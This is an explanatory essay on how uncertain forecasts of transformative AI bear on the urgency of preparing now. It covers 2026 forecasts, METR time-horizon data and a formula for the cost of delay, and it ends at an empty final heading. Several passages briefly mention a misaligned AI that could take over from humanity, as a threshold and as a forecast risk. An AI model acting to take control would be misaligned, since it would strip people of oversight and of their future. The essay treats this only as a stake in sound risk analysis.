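# Uncertain timelines to transformative AI and the urgency of acting now

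## What is the argument from an uncertain date to acting now?

Artificial intelligence (AI) may one day change civilisation as much as the industrial revolution did, but nobody knows when. Forecasters disagree by decades, and the more careful ones give a wide range of years around their own best guess. Several researchers argue that because the date is uncertain, some of the preparation should start now rather than wait for better information. Holden Karnofsky made an early version of this argument in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a post for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The philosopher Toby Ord later took up the question in *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought.

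### What counts as transformative AI

Karnofsky called the event transformative AI. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because the definition is based on AI's effect on the world, a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities, if the ones it had were enough to remake the economy or greatly speed up science.

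The definition of transformative AI sets a very high bar. Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague of Karnofsky's, reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019) that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because they had heard so much about a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something far smaller. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. Those measures changed much more after the industrial revolution than they did with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

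The threshold for transformative AI is high but imprecise. Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, under which AI would qualify if, for instance, it could do the tasks behind more than half of the world's wages at about the cost of hiring people. He conceded that even this was far from precise. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed sorting AI's effects into levels, because much of what people already called transformative fell well short of an industrial revolution. Ord gives three examples of the threshold he has in mind: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (if its goals conflicted with what people want), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress.

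None of these thresholds would be easy to recognise at the time. Nobody can safely test the ability to take over, it takes years to establish that unemployment is permanent, and technological progress has no agreed unit. The thresholds could also be crossed years apart. In an interview with Rob Wiblin in July 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord compared a newly trained superintelligent system to a brilliant graduate, who would still be applying for entry-level jobs. Senior competence might follow after six months in some occupations and after 20 years in others. Research could therefore be advancing rapidly while most people still had work.

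Ord thinks the concept is useful despite this. He imagines hikers looking up at a mountain that rises through the clouds. From the valley, they can sensibly plan for the stretch inside the cloud and bring a rope for it, even though the haze will thicken so gradually on the slope that nobody can identify the step at which they entered. A planner could choose a more precise milestone, such as the year in which AI can do 99% of today's remote jobs, but a forecast of that year depends on how hard the last few jobs are, and she still has to guess how it relates to the moment she cares about. Ord told Wiblin that he thinks of transformative AI as "the deadline for alignment", where alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Plans that produce results only after that point may come too late or no longer suit the world as it is then.

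### How to read a timeline

A person's timeline is a probability distribution that shows how likely they think transformative AI is to arrive in each year. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 holds the view below. The numbers are illustrative.

| By the end of | Chance that transformative AI has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2029 | 10% |
| 2033 | 26% |
| 2040 | 50% |
| 2055 | 75% |
| 2075 | 90% |

Suppose too that her curve, plotted by year, rises quickly to a peak in 2033 and then falls slowly, a shape called right-skewed. This shape is natural for an arrival date, because the event cannot happen before today but can happen arbitrarily late, or never.

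The peak is the mode, the single most likely year. This forecaster gives only about a 25% chance that transformative AI will arrive by the end of that year, 2033, though people easily mistake the mode for a prediction. The median, here 2040, is the year by which arrival is as likely as not. Her 10th percentile is 2029, meaning she gives a 10% chance of arrival by then, and her 90th percentile is 2075. The 46 years between them are her 80% interval, and she gives a 20% chance that the true date falls outside it. A forecaster whose 80% interval spans decades has a broad timeline. Real curves look much the same. Ord points out that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting powerful AI early, gives only a 27% chance that it will arrive by the peak year of his own distribution.

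A single year leaves out most of this forecast. The forecaster gives a 10% chance that transformative AI will arrive in the next three years, but if pressed to name a year she would probably say 2040, and a listener might well conclude that nothing much will happen before the late 2030s.

### Importance and urgency

Whether a chance of that size calls for action today depends on the difference between importance and urgency, which people often blur. A period is important to the extent that a lot depends on what happens in it. An action is urgent to the extent that delaying it loses expected value, which is the value of each outcome weighted by its probability. Adding money to a parking meter with two minutes left is urgent but hardly important. The year in which a family buys its house may be the most important of its financial life, but if the seller has agreed to hold the price until June,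 signing in May costs no more than signing in March.

With AI, too, how important a period is and how urgent it is to act are separate questions. The coming decades might be among the most consequential in history, though this is debated, and still leave ample time to prepare if preparation were quick. Delay could also be harmful in a period no more important than many others.

Delay is harmful in large part because of lead time, the time between starting a piece of work and its taking effect. Ord puts the lead time of a book at about five years, counting the wait for a publisher and the year or more before it has much influence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell used the same idea to answer complacent colleagues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). He asked whether anyone would wait until 2068 to begin work if astronomers found a large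 asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would, because even with the date certain, nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take.

How much good a piece of work does also depends on when transformative AI arrives. Leverage is the amount of good the work does if AI arrives at a particular time, regardless of how likely that time is. Ord gives the example of a town below a volcano, where some experts fear an eruption within a year and others think it could be ten years or more away. An evacuation plan does a great deal of good if the eruption comes early. Earthworks to divert the lava do none in that case, because nobody could finish them in time, but they might save the town if the eruption is a decade away.

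Finally, neglectedness is how little effort others put into a problem. The less they put in, the more extra effort tends to achieve, because the best opportunities are still open. Karnofsky used neglectedness as a criterion for choosing causes, along with importance and tractability (whether work on the problem can make a difference). In 2016 he judged the risks of advanced AI to be highly neglected. Ord thinks that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected today than they will be later, which adds to the value of effort now.

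### The argument step by step

In these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Transformative AI could arrive soon, with a probability that is not negligible.
2. The stakes are very high.
3. Useful preparation takes years.
4. The date will not become clear early enough to leave those years.
5. When the stakes are very high, people should prepare for a credible possibility even if they think another outcome likelier.

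Therefore, some preparation should start now.

The claims about arrival, lead times and warning are empirical, so evidence could show any of them to be false. The claim about stakes is also largely empirical, but it requires a value judgement about how bad a loss of human control would be. The rule about preparing for less likely outcomes belongs to the theory of rational choice. Writers often leave this rule unstated, but no advice follows from the other claims without it.

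In this argument, "soon" means before the preparation could be finished. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that the only defensible position on the date was very high uncertainty, and in the same post gave at least a 10% chance of arrival within 20 years. He considered that window urgent from a philanthropist's point of view, though few people would call 20 years urgent. His reason was that foundations do much of their good by supporting fields and institutions that grow slowly. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, goes further and argues that even AI a century away could merit serious concern now, because nobody knows how long it will take to solve the technical problems or to reduce the danger of an arms race. That version rests almost entirely on the stakes and on unknown lead times, and it will persuade fewer people.

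Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm but thought that misuse or a major accident could be a global catastrophe. A 1% chance of human extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, according to a rough calculation in Ord's interview with Wiblin. That is more than in the Second World War, even before counting future generations.

The claim about lead times assumes that people can do useful work before anyone knows what the decisive systems will look like. This was Karnofsky's biggest reservation. He had given significant weight to the possibility that AI would change so much in the meantime that technical work done today would probably be irrelevant. He moved away from this view partly because researchers had shown him open problems that seemed worth solving whenever transformative AI arrives, and partly because the objection is much weaker if it arrives within 20 years.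 The second reason is a good one, because transformative systems that arrive soon are likely to resemble present ones. The doubt about usefulness is therefore weakest in the case of early arrival, which is also the case that makes acting now urgent.

The claim that the date will not become clear in time is more contentious. Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to resolve before it is too late for all but the bluntest responses. One reason to agree with him is that the threshold is vague. Another is that AI capability is hard to measure. As Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026), it has no scale like degrees Celsius, where every unit is the same size, so benchmark scores cannot settle whether progress is accelerating or stalling. Even the companies that build the systems have trouble telling. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report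 by the AI company Anthropic and found that the company's survey on model use gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before AI fully automates it. METR has since reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

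People may also hesitate to act for social reasons. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, cites a psychology experiment in which smoke seeps into a room. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but far less often when they were with others. Yudkowsky thinks this is because people fear looking foolish more than they fear wasting effort. A fire alarm lets people leave without embarrassment, and he expected no equivalent for AI.

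This doesn't rule out a useful warning. Ord himself expects that, if progress is gradual, political leaders near the threshold will be able to see the danger just by looking at what existing systems can do. The argument can still hold, because it requires only that the warning come too late for work with a long lead time. This seems fairly likely for a new research field or an international treaty, but much less obvious for an emergency rule that a government could pass in a few months.

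Ord describes a mayor who breaks the rule of rational choice. The mayor hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as before because the experts also find it credible that it won't. The mayor may have every fact right, but mistakenly treats the likelier outcome as the only possible one. The rule supports only *some* preparation, though, and the five premises don't establish how much to do or which measures to begin with. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

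This argument is for people like the forecaster in the table, who expects transformative AI around 2040 and may feel that the work can wait. Someone who is confident that it will arrive within a few years already has a reason to prepare. If the forecaster waited until January 2034 to start, there would be a 26% chance, by her own figures, that transformative AI would arrive before she began. If the project took five years, the chance that it would arrive before she finished would be more than 40%.

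## How wide is the range of plausible dates?

Informed people who looked at much the same evidence in 2026 gave median dates from 2027 to the 2050s. The earliest come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their dates forward in the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. The latest come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events.

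Several individual forecasts fall in between. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave his forecast in a comment on the AI Futures Project's earlier *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The researcher Ege Erdil gave his on 27 November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted. Patel had announced a change of mind two weeks before, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Ord restated his forecast to Wiblin in July.

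| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Threshold | Middle estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | 2027 | Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | About 2028 | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the author |
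| Patel | November | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | None given |
| Greenblatt | Spring | Full automation of AI research and development | About 2031 | 25% by mid-2028 |
| Ord | July | AI that could take over, and that doubles the pace of science and technology | 2038 | 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Erdil | November | Full automation | 2040 | About 20% for an intelligence explosion before 2029 |
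| Superforecasters | April–May | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 2047, if before 2100 | 20% that it does not come before 2100 |
| AI experts | April–May | AGI | 2050, if before 2100 | Middle half from 2039 to 2065; 20% that it does not come before 2100 |

The survey medians apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying by that 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the experts' overall halfway point falls in the late 2050s, later than the survey medians suggest. But the question was demanding, because panelists had to say when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Such a system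 could exist for a while before most of a panel agreed that it did.

Earlier in 2026, Patel had put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He attributes the change largely to the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, gave no probability distribution, but in November he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. Because AI can't take over before it is able to, anyone who agrees with Christiano must think that the arrival of transformative AI, in Ord's sense, by the end of 2029 is at least as likely as a takeover by then.

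### The evidence behind the earliest dates

Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that since October 2025 AI capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range for the speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.) METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

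*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a doubling in the pace of capability progress implies a far larger speed-up in researchers' work. A model's capability depends on its training computing power and the quality of its algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which also use computing power. If those two inputs matter equally, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up four to nine times. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, raises the figure to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. If the process compounds, her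 naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Lifland and colleagues tried several extrapolations of their own. Extending the recent improvement in AI systems' "research taste", their skill at choosing what to investigate, gives a date of July or September 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Extending Anthropic employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. When the group keeps only the runs of its full model that match METR's estimate, the median is February 2027.

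These are serious arguments, but few people can check the evidence for them. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026 below 4%. Lifland and colleagues reasonably moved their dates, but a model that missed so badly could also miss in the other direction. Their forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much, so a forecast of what will actually happen should be somewhat later.

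### Why METR's time horizons do not settle the date

The best-known public evidence on the pace of progress is METR's measurement of time horizons. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, have an AI system attempt the tasks, and fit a curve to show how its chance of success changes as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 50%. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, though the system itself may not work for two hours.

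Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

Suppose transformative AI required a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. Getting there from 27 hours takes a little over six doublings, which at the present pace would be complete in autumn 2028. If it required a century of work instead, a hundred times as much, the date would be only two years later, in autumn 2030. Even if each doubling took twice as long, the two dates would be 2030 and 2034. People who accept METR's findings but don't expect transformative AI until the 2040s or later must doubt that the trend will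 last, or that a long horizon on these tasks amounts to transformative AI.

Measurement errors explain very little of the disagreement. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the present pace that shifts a date by only about four months. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks. This possible bias is untested and could change the doubling time.

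Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem. For AI systems, tasks that take a person two minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. But outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length, so the finding casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on its continuation.

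The choice of tasks matters more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) names it as the most important source of uncertainty, since there are only about 230 tasks and the results depend heavily on which ones are included. Most have answers that a computer can check, which also makes them the easiest to train a model on, by letting it try repeatedly and rewarding what works. Ord pointed out to Wiblin that an AI learning to run a café this way would have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first. METR's newest results give some evidence that models do worse on tasks that are harder to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical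 arguments. If choosing a research direction is more like these tasks than like coding, horizons could keep doubling while people remain essential to AI research.

Data from inside the companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, while Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI and nine at Google. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the 26.7 hours is extrapolated and almost equals the longest horizon METR has measured at the much easier standard of 50%. In May, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, which is about 15 times OpenAI's figure rather than 133 times.

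By the arithmetic above, a 15-fold gap would add a little over a year to the timeline if AI improved as fast at real work as at METR's tasks. More importantly, Naam claims that it improves more slowly at real work, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. Four months at one company is weak evidence, and Naam considers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead. But if the slower growth continues, it would justify adding many years.

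Even enthusiasts for the trend disagree about where it leads. In August the AI Futures Project conceded that nobody knows what horizon would correspond to the full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon would. It also said that people disagree strongly about whether the doublings will speed up. Ord expects a slowdown, because computing power for AI grew quickly partly as companies spent more and diverted chips from other uses, and neither can continue indefinitely.

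### "Long" timelines have become short

In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner describes how forecasts on both sides of this debate have shortened. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines expected advanced AI in perhaps 10 to 20 years, and wanted to start work because preparation might take that long. People with long timelines saw no sign that it would arrive within 30 years and thought such work premature. By 2025, the short camp was talking about the next five years, while many in the long camp had come to expect human-level AI in 10 or 20.

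Erdil's median of 2040, for example, is 14 years away, which would once have counted as a short timeline, and it's earlier than his previous median of 2045 for the automation of all remote work. The average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years until AGI to about five within five years. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and again in 2023, and expected arrival times shortened by about 30% between the two surveys. However, Toner's observation is about the middle of people's forecasts, and a distribution can move earlier without getting narrower. The surveyed researchers' combined 80% intervals still ran from years to centuries.

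One of the boldest short-timeline forecasts is nearly due. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later Amodei was more cautious, calling it possible by then and almost certain by 2030. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but called the prediction unlikely to come true.

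Amodei's forecast has not come true as of early December 2026. Public models can do in a day what takes a skilled programmer several days, but METR's staff could use none of the evaluations that the models designed, which is hard to reconcile with "almost all things". The forecast could still come true in 2027, and it now looks better than most of the forecasts that people considered sensible at the time. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that it would have been reasonable to expect whatever the leaders promised in six months to take between six and 18 months. Multiplying Amodei's two to three years by the same factor of one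 to three gives a range from 2027 to the start of 2034, though a rule that fits forecasts of a few months may not fit longer ones.

Other records from 2026 match Todd's. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts and superforecasters expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year to be about three and a half hours. METR measured one of more than three hours before the survey closed. Cotra reported in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that by early March her January forecast for 2026 time horizons was clearly too conservative.

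### Ord's case for a broad distribution

In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines rather than choose between short and long ones, because well-informed people disagree so much that a narrow range would mean giving equally capable peers very little chance of being right. He adds that many well-informed people have broad distributions themselves.

In Kokotajlo's forecast from earlier in 2026, the most likely year for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028 and the median was 2030, but the 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. The chance of such AI arriving was 28% in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later than that. In 2023 the research group Epoch AI collected leading estimates, and none had an 80% interval narrower than 50 years.

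Forecasters often widen their ranges by hand, too. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project looked at a model that gave a 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. Automated coding here means that a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, a milestone well short of transformative AI.

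Experts also revise their forecasts substantially. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the start of 2029. Later that year, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he lowered it to about 15%. In 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised it to just under 30% and added that his guesses were unstable on reflection. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland likewise pushed their dates back during 2025. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo then brought his median for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland brought his forward from early 2032 to mid-2030. Forecasters whose medians move by more than a year in three months have good reason to distrust a range of only a few years.

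Ord's first reason, disagreement among peers, is less secure, because averaging people's distributions isn't always the right way to combine their opinions. The variance of the averaged distribution equals the mean of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means, so the further apart the experts are, the wider the result. But if two surveyors measure a field with separate instruments and get slightly different lengths, someone who hears both should be more confident than either, since their errors will partly cancel. Disagreement should widen a forecast when people share the same evidence but differ over which model of the world to apply to it.

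Forecasts of AI are mostly of this second kind. Erdil and Kokotajlo, for example, have both seen METR's chart but disagree about what it implies. So averaging seems roughly right here. Ord's remark that experts bring diverse evidence from different fields counts slightly against his own position, though, because separate evidence, properly combined, should narrow the range.

The forecasters may also not all count as peers. By Todd's scores, those who expected faster progress deserve more weight than the superforecasters. But the scores cover only 18 months, and someone who is right about next year's benchmarks can still be wrong about whether the last obstacles will take two years or 20 to overcome.

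Deference therefore makes it hard to dismiss either end of Ord's interval of 3 to 100 years, though it doesn't establish that particular interval. Suppose someone gives a quarter of the weight to forecasters who put the chance of expert-beating AI before 2028 at 50%, which is about the middle of the AI Futures Project's range. Even if everyone else gave it no chance, the combined figure would be 12.5%. The illustrative forecaster in the first section, with a median of 2040, allowed only 10% by the end of 2029. By the same calculation, giving Erdil's median a quarter of the weight leaves at least a 12.5% chance that full automation comes after 2040.

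### How much of the spread comes from different thresholds?

Much of the apparent disagreement in the table arises because these people are forecasting different events. FutureSearch, which tracks how leading forecasters' dates change, uses a single definition of AGI for all of them and admits that this is a bit of a stretch for some. Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, but the best experts in every field only by 2030. Erdil sees a sizeable chance of an intelligence explosion this decade, yet his median date for full automation is 2040.

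The Forecasting Research Institute's survey gives an unusually clear case because the same panel answered two questions. The first was how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that it would rank with a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would be larger still, for a total of 35% for something close to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. The second question was about AGI, and experts' medians implied only about a 20% chance of it by 2039. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since one is a mean and the other comes from medians, but some experts apparently think AI could transform society before it meets a demanding test of general competence.

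The thresholds could also be reached in the opposite order. METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic concerns AI capabilities at one company, while Ord's threshold is a doubled pace of science and technology worldwide. The first could happen years before the second if research outside computing has to wait for laboratories, factories and clinical trials.

Forecasts differ less when people answer the same question, but they still differ. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, though their distributions were broad and overlapped a great deal. Vague thresholds therefore account for part of the range in the table, and probably for much of the gap between the AI Futures Project and the survey. But they can't explain why one person with one threshold in mind would give an interval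 of 25 years or more.

Planners often learn more from the differences between thresholds than from the average across them. A researcher whose work has to influence how companies automate AI research should look at the first row of the table, where the dates are earliest. A government preparing for mass unemployment has more reason to look at forecasts of full automation.

### Have the results of late 2026 narrowed the range?

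Kokotajlo and Patel have both moved their estimates earlier. In the spring, Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance of expert-level AI by January 2029. By November, he and his co-authors gave a 35–65% chance of a similar milestone a year sooner. Patel's estimate moved by several years. The expert survey closed in May, before these changes, and its panel would probably give earlier dates today.

The disagreement has shrunk much less. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's and Erdil's medians were about 15 years apart. The gap between the AI Futures Project and Erdil is now about 12 years, though the thresholds differ somewhat in both comparisons. Erdil gave his median of 2040 a week after METR published its new time horizons and three weeks after its report on Anthropic. Relative to how long each side expects to wait, they are further apart than before, since the AI Futures Project expects a year or two and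 Erdil expects 14.

The new evidence mainly affects the early end of the range. If AI already accelerates its own development, very early arrival becomes more likely, and someone who held Ord's distribution in July could reasonably move its 10th percentile from 2029 to 2027 or 2028. The case for late arrival depends on obstacles that a rising trend would not yet reveal, such as a shortage of chips, skills that nobody knows how to train, or a missing idea, so a few good months in 2026 can't rule it out. Ord suggested to Wiblin that if scaling had not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, that might be a sign that something more was needed.

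## How can a modest chance of early arrival make action urgent?

The forecaster in the first section gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 and a 26% chance by the end of 2033. Her median is 2040. Suppose that at the end of 2026 she is considering a three-year project that will do good only if she finishes it before AI arrives. If she starts at once, she will finish at the end of 2029, and if she waits four years, she will finish at the end of 2033. The wait matters only if AI arrives between those dates, because she would be too late for an earlier arrival and in time for a later one whether or not she waited. Her figures imply a 16% chance of that. Waiting therefore lowers the project's expected value by 16% of what it would be worth if finished in time, even though she thinks AI will probably arrive after both dates.

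### What a delay costs

The same reasoning works for any forecast. Let *T* be the number of years until transformative AI arrives, *L* the lead time of a piece of work, and *d* the number of years by which someone puts it off. Work that starts today comes too late with probability P(*T* < *L*). Work that starts after the delay comes too late with probability P(*T* < *L* + *d*). The delay therefore costs a share of the work's value equal to the difference between them:

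P(*L* < *T* < *L* + *d*)

Urgency thus depends on how likely AI is to arrive in the years just after the work would be finished, and only indirectly on the median arrival date. The chance that AI will arrive during the delay itself, which people naturally ask about, is the right measure only for work that takes effect at once.

In his essay for Forethought, Ord uses P(*T* < *L*) to judge whether he should write another book. After publishing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he thought AI might arrive too soon for another to matter. He now finds that argument weaker. He gives AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within a book's five-year lead time, so the project keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. That makes the book worth considering but not urgent. Postponing it for three years would lower the chance that it is ready before AI arrives by whatever probability he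 gives to an arrival between five and eight years from now.

These costs depend heavily on the width of the forecast. The table below illustrates this with two lognormal curves, which are right-skewed curves where the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Both have a median of 12 years from 2026, which matches Ord's median of 2038. The broad curve has its 10th percentile at 3 years and its 90th at about 48 (σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm, is about 1.08). The narrow curve has its 10th percentile at 7 years and its 90th at 20 (σ is 0.4).

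| Lead time | Broad curve: chance that work started now is too late | Broad curve: value lost to a three-year delay | Narrow curve: chance that work started now is too late | Narrow curve: value lost to a three-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 14% | Almost 0 | 0.3% |
| 5 years | 21% | 14% | 1% | 14% |
| 10 years | 43% | 10% | 32% | 25% |

The broad curve gives a chance of arrival within five years close to Ord's 1 in 5, but Ord gives more probability to late arrival, with a 90th percentile of 100 years.

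A wide range of possible arrival dates makes quick measures more urgent and slow ones less so. Delaying a one-year measure by three years does nearly 50 times as much harm under the broad forecast as under the narrow one. Someone with the narrow forecast can be almost sure of having time for the measure later, while someone with the broad forecast can't, even though both would give the same year as their best guess. Delaying a ten-year project does more harm under the narrow forecast, because that forecast concentrates its probability in the years just after the project would finish, while the broad one spreads much of it over earlier and later decades.

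The losses compare differently when measured as a share of the work's remaining value. A ten-year project on the broad curve has only a 57% chance of being in time, so a drop of 10 percentage points removes about 17% of its remaining value. All three kinds of work lose a similar share to a delay on the broad curve, between 15% and 18%. The ten-year project still loses much more on the narrow curve, at 38%.

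Major legislation falls somewhere in the middle of the table. Bengio and colleagues note that laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the capabilities of the best AI systems improve from month to month. If a law has a lead time of five years, delaying it is equally harmful under both curves, so its supporters and opponents don't need to agree on how wide the forecast should be.

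A loss of 14% matters only if the work is worth a lot. A measure might lower the risk of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point if it were ready in time. By the rough calculation in the first section, that would prevent 8 million expected deaths, and a three-year delay would mean failing to prevent more than a million of them. The probability here is about the same as that of rolling a six with one die, so the result doesn't depend on multiplying a huge stake by a tiny chance.

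The rule assumes that work is worthless if it is late and equally valuable whenever it is in time. But some projects, such as building a research field, produce useful results long before they are complete, so an early arrival would not waste all the effort. The rule also assumes that the same work is equally good whenever it starts, which is often false. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* describes several ways in which the date of the work changes its value. Nearsightedness favours working later, because people are more likely to prepare for the wrong thing when a danger is further off. Course setting favours working early, because a field or a company is easier to steer before it has gone far in one direction. So does what Ord calls serial depth, where each step depends on the one before and extra people can't make up for a late start.

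Neglectedness can add a good deal to the cost of delay. Ord thinks that in some cases the advantage of working while the field is small outweighs the risk of finishing too late. If an extra researcher achieved 5% less each year as the field grew, waiting three years would cost 14% of the value of their work, as much as the risk of missing the deadline costs in the table's first row. (Whether the money could grow in the meantime and do more good later is a separate matter.)

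### Two mistakes in policy

Ord finds two mistakes all too common in the policy world, and we can use the rule to estimate the loss from each. The first is to treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever credible date one likes, as the mayor beside the volcano did. Ord expects many government ministers to do the same once an expert has explained how wide the range is. A minister who plans on AI arriving in 12 years because the evidence doesn't rule it out has replaced the broad curve with a very narrow one. The loss from putting off a one-year measure then seems to be 0.3% or less, when it is really 14%. Anyone who settles on 2028 and drops all slow work makes the same mistake in the other direction.

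Other people accept the whole range of possible timelines but decide to wait until it narrows. Ord grants that waiting sometimes works, but he thinks that with AI it amounts to choosing one of the "bluntest and least effective options". A government that waits for a clear warning rules out every measure that takes longer than the warning allows, whether or not it realises this.

How serious this is depends on how early the warning comes. With five years' notice, most of the measures in the table's first row and some in the second would still be possible. But the results of late 2026 left forecasters about as divided as before, which gives little reason to expect early warning.

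### Waiting for the experts to agree

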